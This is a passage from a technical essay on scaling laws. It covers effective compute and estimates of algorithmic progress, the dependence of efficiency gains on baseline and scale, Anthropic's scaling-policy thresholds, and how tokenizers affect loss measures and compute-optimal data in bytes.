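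*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) begins to develop a theory for predicting which effective quantity shrinks. It studies a linear model trained one example at a time, with rounding at every step. If the typical rounding error is the same for all numbers, as in integer formats, the bound on the model's error behaves as though the model were smaller. If the rounding error grows in proportion to the number, as in floating-point formats, the model keeps its full effective size. Both kinds of rounding reduce the effective amount of data and add an error of their own. This would explain why effective parameters worked for Kumar and colleagues' integer formats and an added penalty worked better for floating-point formats. The claim about model size rests on upper bounds, and a linear model is very different from a transformer. If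 the result holds for transformers, an effective parameter count is the wrong correction for the floating-point formats that developers mostly train in.

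## Effective compute and the choice of baseline

Effective compute applies the same conversion to a whole training method. Suppose a developer changes the architecture and the optimizer, and the new method needs 10²² FLOPs to reach a loss that took the old one 5 × 10²². The compute-equivalent gain is then 5, and the new model's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by this gain, or 5 × 10²² FLOPs. Forecasters use effective compute to separate progress in methods from growth in spending, and the AI company Anthropic has used it in its safety policy.

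### The assumption of a constant gain

Comparing two methods at a single scale gives the gain at that scale. Calling a method five times as efficient without naming a scale assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, so that with any amount of compute C, the new method reaches the loss that the old one reaches with 5C. Under the compute law L = E + K/C^κ, this happens only if the two methods share the same E and κ and differ in K. The gain is then (K_old/K_new)^(1/κ), and adopting the new method has the same effect on the law as changing the unit of compute.

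If the exponents differ, no single number will do. Take an old method whose reducible loss falls as C^−0.05 and a new one whose reducible loss falls as C^−0.06, and suppose they reach the same loss at some budget C₀. They match elsewhere when

(C_old/C₀)^0.05 = (C_new/C₀)^0.06

so the gain, C_old/C_new, is (C_old/C₀)^(1/6):

| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
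|---|---|---|
| C₀ | C₀ | 1 |
| 10⁴ × C₀ | 2,154 × C₀ | 4.6 |
| 10⁸ × C₀ | 4.6 million × C₀ | 21.5 |

The answer also depends on which method's budget one holds fixed. If the new method gets 10⁴ × C₀, the old one needs 6.3 times as much to match it, not 4.6 times. Below C₀ the new method is worse, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would reject it.

### An estimate from published models

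Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the gain from the historical record. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard test texts, and fitted a version of the joint law in which methods improve steadily with the publication date Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here a and b are the yearly rates at which developers get more out of each parameter and each token. Since C is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b even when physical compute stays the same. In their preferred fit, it doubles every 8.4 months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while physical compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude.

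The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first gave a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months for the doubling time. The conference version gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. Over ten years, doubling every 22 months would produce a 44-fold gain, while doubling every 2 months would produce a gain of about 10¹⁸.

In this formula the gain depends on the date but not on the scale. Ho and colleagues knew that this might be wrong, since better methods could also change the exponents. They therefore compared about 90 versions of their model by how well each predicted losses left out of the fit. The preferred version explained about 91 percent of the variance, and versions that allowed for different or changing exponents explained 88 to 91 percent. The data are therefore only very weak evidence that the gain is the same at every scale.

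Historical data are hardly better, because the newest models also tend to be the largest. If a method helps large models more than small ones, a regression on publication dates will count growth in scale as progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias may cut the estimated gain about tenfold.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

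Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000 by experiment. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats per token, which all versions could reach.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the data before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
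| The AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The gains did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" in which they reversed four of the changes made since 2017 together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that led the field before transformers, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. Multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7, and they measured 7.9. (Both measured figures come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual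 runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, so the measurements are themselves uncertain.)

They explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Replacing a modern component with an old one therefore makes the modern component look more valuable than it was when engineers introduced it. The gain from rotary encoding, for example, depends on the network around it.

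Gundlach and colleagues included rough estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested: factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for tokenizers. This brought their total to about 76, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### A gap that widens with scale

To look for the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best losses at each compute budget, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. The exponent for the reducible loss was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. So the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent, while the changes since 2017 and the choice of optimizer hardly affected it.

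According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 nats, 29 at 4.4 nats, and about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. The last figure agrees fairly well with Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 60-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

The exponents also determine how far apart two models are in effective compute. Suppose one model has half the reducible loss of another. On the transformer curve, this difference corresponds to a factor of about 1,700 in compute, since 2^(1/0.093) is about 1,700. The factor is about 31,000 on the LSTM curve and 91 with the constants of 2022. Temperature had a similar problem until Thomson's definition, but nobody has found a baseline for effective compute that is as well justified.

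A gain can also fall and then rise with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute was saved by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice. Assuming the joint law of 2022 is correct, their formula gives a gain of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 1.0 at 10¹⁹, 1.8 at 10²¹ and 7 at 10²³. The two rules nearly coincide around 10¹⁹ FLOPs and diverge on either side.

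They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers that followed the 2020 advice contributes a factor of 352, and the better division of compute contributes 3.7. The improvements with constant gains together contribute 2.6, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixtures of experts. The product is about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the historical estimate. The first two gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88 percent of the product on a logarithmic scale. But at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the whole gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give computer chips in ten years.

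### How far the small models reach

The extrapolation reaches a 2023 compute budget some 65,000 times larger than that of the largest transformer in these experiments. That model had 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, which comes to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the 6ND formula. To test the total's sensitivity, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the fitted coefficient fixed, which also changes the losses within the measured range, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

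The LSTM baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues used one-layer LSTMs, which did better than two-layer ones at every size they tried, and tuned learning rates the same way for LSTMs and transformers. Their transformer exponent is close to the one Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer. Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own experiments on data selection, tokenizers or mixtures of experts, and they left out everything since 2023.

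The evidence that the LSTM and transformer exponents differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total. In an earlier study of speech models, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found that loss fell faster with scale for transformers than for LSTMs. A difference in exponents rules out a constant gain, whether the right total for 2023 is 500 or 35,000.

### Fast progress from one baseline and none from another

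Gundlach and colleagues use an example to show that a series of gains can grow exponentially while nobody invents anything. A company trains a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time. Its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the curves for the two architectures diverge as compute increases. Its gain over an ordinary transformer is 2 every year, assuming that mixtures of experts have a constant gain.

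The choice of baseline matters more here than the choice of base year did in the computer-and-bread example. The two base years gave GDP growth rates of 50 and 33 percent, while the two baselines here give 63 percent and zero. If most historical gains came from methods that work better at scale, developers with large budgets benefited more than those with small budgets. Limits on compute would then also slow measured progress in algorithms, which forecasts usually treat as separate from growth in compute.

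Fixing the target avoids the problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. As a simple example, it uses the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Getting this figure doesn't require extrapolating a curve. However, it describes progress only at GPT-2's level, and training time can also fall because engineers use their chips more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would have to include scale dependence and performance on tasks.

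### The Solow residual

Economists have a similar quantity. In 1957 Robert Solow asked how much of the growth in American output came from more capital and labour. He weighted the growth of each input by its share of income and subtracted the sum from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital receives 30 percent of income. The inputs then account for 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 percent, and the remaining 1.1 percent is the Solow residual. Economists usually interpret it as technical progress, but Moses Abramovitz called such a remainder a "measure of our ignorance".

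Ho and colleagues' yearly rate is the same kind of remainder. It includes the effects of better architectures, cleaner data, more careful tuning and mistakes in counting. If a company's software overstates a model's FLOPs threefold, as happened in one of the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, the method will look three times less efficient than it is. The Solow residual shrinks when economists measure inputs better, for example by counting an engineer's hour as more labour than an untrained worker's. Similarly, with a measure of data quality, researchers could count part of what is now called algorithmic progress as growth in an input.

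Both calculations also assume neutrality. Solow assumed that technical progress raises output by the same proportion whatever amounts of capital and labour the economy uses, which corresponds to assuming a constant gain. AI researchers are better placed than economists to test their assumption, because they can train a modern network without an innovation such as rotary encoding, whereas economists cannot rerun history without a technology such as the transistor.

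### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Loss on encyclopedia or newspaper text misses much of what developers now work on, such as the training that follows pretraining. Some recent studies therefore estimate gains from test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed

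capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a training recipe. With the average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the gain is about 6 times a year.

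The choice of model family strongly affects the result. The estimated gain is 4 times a year using the Llama 2 models, where k is 0.20, and 20 times a year using the Llama 3.1 models, where k is 0.12. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. When k is low, the formula attributes little of the improvement to compute and more of it to better methods. The formula also assumes that k is constant over time, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that there were too few data to test whether gains depend on scale.

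Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the scores of 809 models from 2022 to 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to estimate how much efficiency varies between companies. They regressed the log-odds of a correct answer on training compute, release period and developer, then converted the effects of period and developer into equivalent amounts of compute. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as compute-efficient between periods about a year and a half apart. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

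Models from the same company differed almost as much. After adjustment for release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, this ratio was 186, and shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers specifically targeted mathematics. The measured gain thus depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of baseline.

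Counting conventions probably also explain some of the differences between companies. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, larger models whose outputs help to train smaller ones, among the possible sources of a company's advantage. But they calculate compute as 6ND, which leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. A company that trains a small model on a large model's answers therefore looks efficient partly because of this omission.

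The differences in efficiency mattered less at the frontier. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, and the share of the top score that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute rose from 77 to 88 percent.

### Effective compute in forecasts and company policy

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the efficiency gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a self-sustaining acceleration without more chips or people. This acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, and existing estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude.

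Tadepalli also uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research that trained models can do with a fixed stock of chips, measured in human researchers. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) count improvements in hardware per dollar as part of effective compute. They compare a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms. The ratio of the developers' effective compute grows without limit, but the difference in their losses shrinks towards zero because both approach the same irreducible loss. On a measure with no upper limit, such as the number of nines in a model's reliability (99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on), the richer developer can keep its lead forever. A large advantage in effective compute may therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on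 what the models are used for.

Companies have had to write rules based on effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of dangerous capabilities whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One of the two criteria was a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant areas. The other was six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques, measured in time because Anthropic had no way to convert them into compute.

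The policy's glossary defines effective compute as "a scaling trend-based metric that accounts for both FLOPs and algorithmic improvements". According to a footnote, effective compute increases by a factor of K when performance on the relevant tasks improves as much as it would from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track it on a weighted mixture of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

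The baseline could determine whether such a rule applies. Suppose a new model's reducible loss on the chosen datasets is 7.5 percent lower than its predecessor's. If the reference curve has an exponent of 0.05, the improvement is equivalent to using 4.8 times the compute, which triggers the assessment. If the exponent is 0.06, the improvement is equivalent to 3.7 times the compute, which does not trigger it. The weight given to each dataset could matter as much, since a model may improve a lot in coding and little in biology.

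The same policy used effective compute to define a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It got this figure by multiplying yearly growth factors of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements after pretraining, the last of which was an informal estimate. Two years of progress in one year would then be an increase of 35², which the policy rounds to 1,000. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the gain from algorithms depends on the growth in training compute, so the factors are not separate sources of progress.

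Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has neither the fourfold trigger nor a glossary, and the words "effective compute" appear only in its record of past changes. The contents page of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), February's complete rewrite of the policy, doesn't list a glossary either. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it judges a newly released model to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

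The multiplication remains in a footnote, where threefold growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency in a year counts as a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would mean roughly an 81-fold scaleup in a year. The threshold itself refers to the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", which Anthropic says has proven difficult to turn into a precise rule.

### Scale, baseline and target

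A gain is a good measurement if its conditions are reported with it. For example, on one corpus of web text with one tokenizer, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than a one-layer LSTM to reach 5.3 nats. If another laboratory repeated the experiment and got a different answer, the two would disagree about a fact. A company choosing between two methods for a planned run needs this kind of number, measured as close as possible to the run's size and on the tasks it cares about.

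Some comparisons of effective compute hold only for a given baseline. If two reference curves differ only by a constant factor in compute, switching between them multiplies every model's effective compute by the same factor, so the ratios between models don't change, just as the ratio of two lengths is the same in feet and metres. If the curves have different exponents, only the order of the models is preserved. Changing the target can change even the order, since one model may do better than another in mathematics but worse on a general exam.

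## Cross-entropy loss and the choice of tokenizer

Researchers estimate effective parameters, data and compute from a loss curve, so these quantities make sense only if a given loss means the same thing for every model. Loss in nats per token means the same thing only for models that share a tokenizer.

Suppose a model gives the word "tokenizer" a probability of 1/16. If its vocabulary has a single token for the word, the loss is ln 16, or 2.77 nats per token. A second model's vocabulary splits the word into "token" and "izer", and the model gives each piece a probability of 1/4. The word still has a probability of 1/16, but the loss is ln 4, or 1.39 nats per token. The second model looks twice as good by this measure, although both models predict the word equally well.

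The same problem appears in untrained models, whose loss is ln V for a vocabulary of size V. Although neither model has learned anything, the loss is 5.5 nats per token if every byte (eight bits of stored text, enough for one unaccented English letter) is its own token, and 11.8 with a vocabulary of 128,000.

With trained models, the effect is smaller but still large compared with the differences that researchers care about. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 4.57 bytes of English text per token for the Llama 3 tokenizer and 6.16 for SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. At these averages, a model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token using the Llama 3 tokenizer predicts text as well as one with a loss of about 2.7 using SuperBPE.

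### Bits per byte

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (nats per token) / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Here 0.693 is ln 2, which converts nats to bits. Both models in the last example score 0.63 bits per byte. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of language models trained on Polish from before 1918, gives a real example. The largest model scores 2.6726 nats per token, and its tokens average 3.356 bytes, so it scores 1.149 bits per byte. The paper describes bits per byte as a measure "which no vocabulary can move". This is correct as a statement about units, because two models that give a text the same total probability have the same bits per byte, however they split it into tokens.

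The conversion also shows how much of a scaling law depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a new tokenizer makes tokens r times as long, and a model of any given size, trained on the same text as before, still reaches the same bits per byte. Its loss per token is then r times as high, and its training text contains r times fewer tokens. Rewritten for the new tokens, the joint law becomes

L = rE + rA/N^α + r^(1−β) × B/D^β

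Going from 4.57 to 6.16 bytes per token gives r = 1.35. In the 2022 law, E then rises from 1.69 to 2.28, A from 406 to 548 and B from 411 to 509, though the models and the language are unchanged. In the 2020 laws of Kaplan and colleagues, the same switch would multiply N_c by 51 and D_c by 17.

A new tokenizer changes the unit of loss, but it also changes the size of the vocabulary layers and the number of steps the model takes to process each sentence, and it may make some patterns easier to learn.

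### What untrained models score

Many researchers go further and call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, dispute this with the same test that discredits loss per token. An untrained model spends log₂ V bits on every token, so its score is

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

As the vocabulary grows, the number of tokens per byte falls and the number of bits per token rises. Schaeffer and Koyejo built vocabularies of up to a million entries from English web text with byte-pair encoding (BPE), the standard method. BPE starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. They then counted tokens in held-out text. The score starts at 8 bits per byte for a vocabulary of 256, falls to 3.24 at 24,114 entries and climbs back to 3.93 at about a million. Between the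 last two sizes, the average token gets 13 percent longer but takes 37 percent more bits.

The best vocabulary size depends on the text. It was 8,271 for computer code, 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian, while the score for Chinese was still falling at the end of the range. The method of building the vocabulary matters too. At a vocabulary of 200,000, untrained models scored 0.88 bits per byte lower with SuperBPE than with ordinary BPE.

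BPE learns common strings from data and turns them into single tokens, so even an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over tokens favours common text. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of k bytes does not have this effect. It has 256^k possible tokens, so an untrained model needs 8k bits to encode each k-byte token, which is exactly 8 bits per byte for every k.

### A second "neutral" measure

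*Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes* (Roh, Oh and Lee, 2020) proposed another remedy, which was to compare each model with a unigram model that ignores context and predicts every token at its overall frequency. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a loss by subtracting the unigram model's loss per token from the language model's. In support of the measure, the paper reported a correlation of 0.989 between this loss and bits per character, which on a fixed text is proportional to bits per byte.

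Schaeffer and Koyejo recovered the 56 points behind this figure from the published plot. The points cover six model sizes, from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters. Larger models do better on both measures, so pooling the sizes produces a high correlation even if the two measures rank vocabularies completely differently. Within individual sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to 0.48. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted each size's average from both measures, the overall correlation fell to 0.057.

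The two measures also favour different vocabularies. The unigram-normalized loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 entries, depending on model size. Bits per character was lowest at 96,256, the largest vocabulary tried, for every size. Some algebra explains the conflict. In matching units,

unigram-normalized loss = (bytes per token) × (model's loss per byte − unigram model's loss per byte)

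so the length of a token, which bits per byte was meant to remove, comes back as a factor.

### The tokenizer trilemma

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can do everything one might want. A measure here assigns a loss to each pair of a tokenizer and a model on each text. The "predictions" of a pair are the probabilities it gives to whole texts, using the tokenizer's standard way of cutting them. One might want three properties:

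- Only the truth scores best. For a given tokenizer, a model whose predictions match the true distribution of texts has a strictly lower expected loss than any model whose predictions differ.
- Same predictions, same score. If two pairs give every text the same probability, they get the same loss, whatever their tokenizers.
- Untrained models tie. Every tokenizer's untrained model has the same expected loss, whatever the true distribution is.

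The theorem states that if two lossless tokenizers have untrained models with different predictions, no measure has all three properties. (A tokenizer is lossless if one can recover the exact text from its tokens.)

To see why, call the tokenizers X and Y, and suppose that the true distribution of texts is exactly what the untrained model on X predicts. Some model on X makes the same predictions as the untrained model on Y. By the first property, the untrained model on X scores better than this copy. By the second, the copy scores the same as the untrained model on Y. The untrained model on X therefore scores better than the untrained model on Y, so they do not tie.

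The proof assumes a model that can match any distribution, so it does not strictly cover networks of a fixed size. It also uses untrained models that are slightly adjusted to assign no probability to token sequences the tokenizer would never produce. Neither restriction makes a perfect measure seem likely.

Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would make untrained models tie, but then two pairs with identical predictions could get different scores. Loss per token lacks the second and third properties.

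A defender of bits per byte can reply that it is meant to score the tokenizer and model together. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns any such pair into a compressor that stores a text in about as many bits as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the pair assigns to it. At 0.95 bits per byte, an English text shrinks to 12 percent of its original size. On this view, 3.24 bits per byte is the right score for the untrained model with 24,114 tokens, because it would compress English to about 40 percent. Schaeffer and Koyejo agree that bits per byte is a good measure of how well a pair compresses text, but they object to reading a difference between two pairs as a difference between two models.

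The reply is convincing for scaling laws. "Same predictions, same score" applies invariance under redescription to loss, and a law can hardly do without it. A tie between untrained models matters less, because nobody fits a scaling law to untrained models and a head start from the tokenizer need not last through training. By the formula above, Limisiewicz and colleagues' tokenizers would give untrained models about 3.71 bits per byte with Llama 3's vocabulary and 2.86 with SuperBPE's. After training with 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best models scored 0.946 and 0.953 respectively, so SuperBPE's lead of 0.85 bits per byte had become a slight deficit. Schaeffer and Koyejo also doubt that a lower score means better answers on tests, but that is a separate question.

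### Measuring data in bytes

Tokenizers also affect D, the amount of training data, and changing the unit of D has improved the law itself. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not specify how long a token is, so it is unclear whether a developer who switches to tokens twice as long should still use 20 per parameter or only 10.

Experiments with ordinary tokenizers can't easily answer this, since longer tokens usually require a larger vocabulary and therefore more parameters. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Byte Latent Transformer, which reads and predicts single bytes but groups them internally into segments, called latent tokens, and does most of its computation on the segments. A new segment starts where the difficulty of predicting the next byte exceeds a threshold. The researchers could adjust this threshold to make the average segment 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or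 12 bytes long without changing the number of parameters.

They trained 988 of these models, and 320 ordinary ones with five tokenizers, from single characters to SuperBPE. Two of the five were versions of the Llama 3 tokenizer with 75 and 90 percent of the vocabulary disabled, which shortens the tokens but leaves the vocabulary layers the same size. The models had 50 million to about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 4 billion to 1.1 trillion bytes, with compute budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

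For each budget C and each number of bytes per token T, Limisiewicz and colleagues found the amount of data that gave the lowest loss, and fitted

best data in bytes = k × C^a × T^b

Since training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, and the number of tokens is the number of bytes divided by T, the best model size is then C^(1−a) × T^(1−b) / (6k). The fitted values, with 95 percent intervals for the exponents, were:

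| | Latent tokens | Ordinary tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| k | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| a, for compute | 0.475 (0.467 to 0.483) | 0.501 (0.471 to 0.532) |
| b, for bytes per token | 0.479 (0.458 to 0.500) | 0.446 (0.387 to 0.506) |

If tokens were the right unit, b would be 1, and doubling the length of a token would double the best number of bytes while leaving the best model size and number of tokens unchanged. If b is 0.5, the compute that longer tokens save should be split equally between more text and more parameters, which keeps the best number of bytes per parameter fixed. The measured values are close to 0.5. According to the latent fit, going from 1 to 12 bytes per token lowers the best number of bytes per parameter by 10 percent and the best number of tokens per parameter by a factor of 13. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the optimum was about 60 bytes per parameter for both kinds of model.

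A simple explanation for the near-equality of a and b is that longer tokens affect the choice between parameters and data only by reducing the compute needed per byte of text. If so, the trainer chooses N and the number of bytes subject to N × bytes = CT/6. Compute C and token length T enter only as the product CT, so their exponents must be equal. The intervals for a and b overlap in both columns.

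Stating the rule in bytes rather than tokens is a good example of finding a better variable, because one constant nearly suffices for all tokenizers instead of each needing its own. Researchers can count the bytes before training starts, so they don't have to fit a conversion factor to the losses, as they do for looped models or repeated text.

The figure of 60 bytes per parameter is less fundamental. It depends on a parameter count N that excludes the vocabulary tables and the byte-level layers, and in the smallest model with the Llama 3 tokenizer, the tables hold 82 million parameters and the rest of the network only 25 million. With that tokenizer, 60 bytes is about 13 tokens. The fit that Meta's researchers made for Llama 3 itself implies 41 tokens per parameter, or nearly 190 bytes at the same token length, but they used different data and a different training recipe. In the latent models,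 where the interval for a excludes 0.5, the ratio also falls by about a quarter between the smallest compute budget and the largest.

### The best length for a token

Counting data in bytes does not make token length irrelevant to the loss. At the best split between parameters and data, Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted

L = L₀C^γ + F log²(C^δ T/T₀) + E

The middle term is zero when T equals T₀/C^δ and grows as T moves away from that value in either direction, so each budget has a best token length. For latent tokens, γ was −0.206 and δ was 0.035, which puts the best length at 3.7 bytes for 10²⁰ FLOPs and 3.3 bytes for 2 × 10²¹. To check the formula, they fitted it to budgets up to 10²¹ and predicted the losses at 2 × 10²¹. The typical error was 0.009 bits per byte, compared with 0.012 for a formula that keeps the best length fixed and 0.026 for one that assumes token length has no effect.

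For ordinary tokenizers δ was 0.129, so the best length falls faster. At the largest budget, the Llama 3 tokenizer with 90 percent of its vocabulary disabled slightly beat the full version, with 0.8466 bits per byte against 0.8479. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that shorter tokens help because the model then spends more computation on each sentence. But the fits can't hold at all scales. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the printed constants give a best length of 2.4 bytes for latent tokens and 0.94 bytes for ordinary ones, which can't be shorter than one byte. The researchers also used one learning rate for all budgets, which could have distorted the trend.

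Tao and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that larger models need larger vocabularies, and therefore longer tokens. They trained models with vocabularies of 4,096 to 96,256 entries and 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary layers. The best number of vocabulary parameters grew with training compute C as C^0.42, and that of other parameters as C^0.50. By their estimate, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model should have had at least 216,000 vocabulary entries instead of 32,000.

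Their formulas show why the best vocabulary size grows with model size. Enlarging their smallest model's vocabulary from 8,192 to 96,256 entries reduces the number of tokens in the same text by 22 percent but more than doubles the number of parameters, so each character takes about 1.7 times as much compute to process. In a model with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters, the same change adds only 10 percent to the parameters, and each character takes 15 percent less compute.

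Limisiewicz and colleagues deliberately removed this effect by keeping the compute used for the vocabulary almost the same for every token length. Tao and colleagues asked how large a vocabulary should be when enlarging it takes more compute, while Limisiewicz and colleagues asked how long tokens should be when the vocabulary takes no extra compute. Both effects could be real. As models grow, the vocabulary layers' share of compute becomes negligible, and the question of token length matters more.

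Limisiewicz and colleagues point to two other differences. They estimate that changing the vocabulary size in BPE only varies token length between about 3 and 4.5 bytes, which is too narrow a range to show the harm from very long tokens. Tao and colleagues also tested all models on contexts with the same number of tokens, so models with longer tokens saw more text before each prediction, which makes prediction easier. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the conflict, since bits per character favoured even larger vocabularies in Tao and colleagues' runs.

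Some of the evidence for the 2024 law is also weak. Tao and colleagues tested it by training two models with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters, one with a vocabulary of 32,000 and one with the predicted optimum of 35,000. The model with the larger vocabulary averaged 48.5 percent over seven tests, and the other averaged 47.9 percent. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate that the law predicts almost no difference in loss between the two. They also found an error in the released code, which divides the vocabulary size by 1,000 before converting characters to tokens. With the correct token counts, the predicted optimum at this budget falls to about 20,000. Tao and colleagues also estimated the best vocabulary size by two other methods, which agreed with their original figures.

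Other work suggests that the best tokenizer changes with scale, but not always in the same direction. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that larger vocabularies caught up with smaller ones as compute grew in diffusion models that fill in hidden tokens. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) ranked tokenizers by bits per byte at several model sizes. About one in eight pairs of tokenizers reversed order between 596 million and 1.27 billion parameters.

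### The same content in different languages

Bytes are a better unit than tokens, but they too come from a code that people designed. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four for a character in most other scripts. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) compares translations of the same text and estimates how many bytes 1,155 languages need relative to English. Burmese needs 5.10 times as many and Georgian 4.34 times. A gigabyte of Georgian therefore holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

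If bytes are the natural unit of data, the best number of bytes per parameter should be the same in every language. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this by training separate latent-token models on five other languages at 10²⁰ FLOPs. They also made an artificial language by inserting a meaningless byte after every byte of English, which doubles the length of the text and adds no content. Dividing or multiplying their results by the relative length of each language shows what happens if one counts content instead of bytes:

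| Text | Bytes for the same content (English = 1) | Best bytes per parameter | The same, adjusted for content | Loss in bits per byte | The same, adjusted for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62.1 | 62 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
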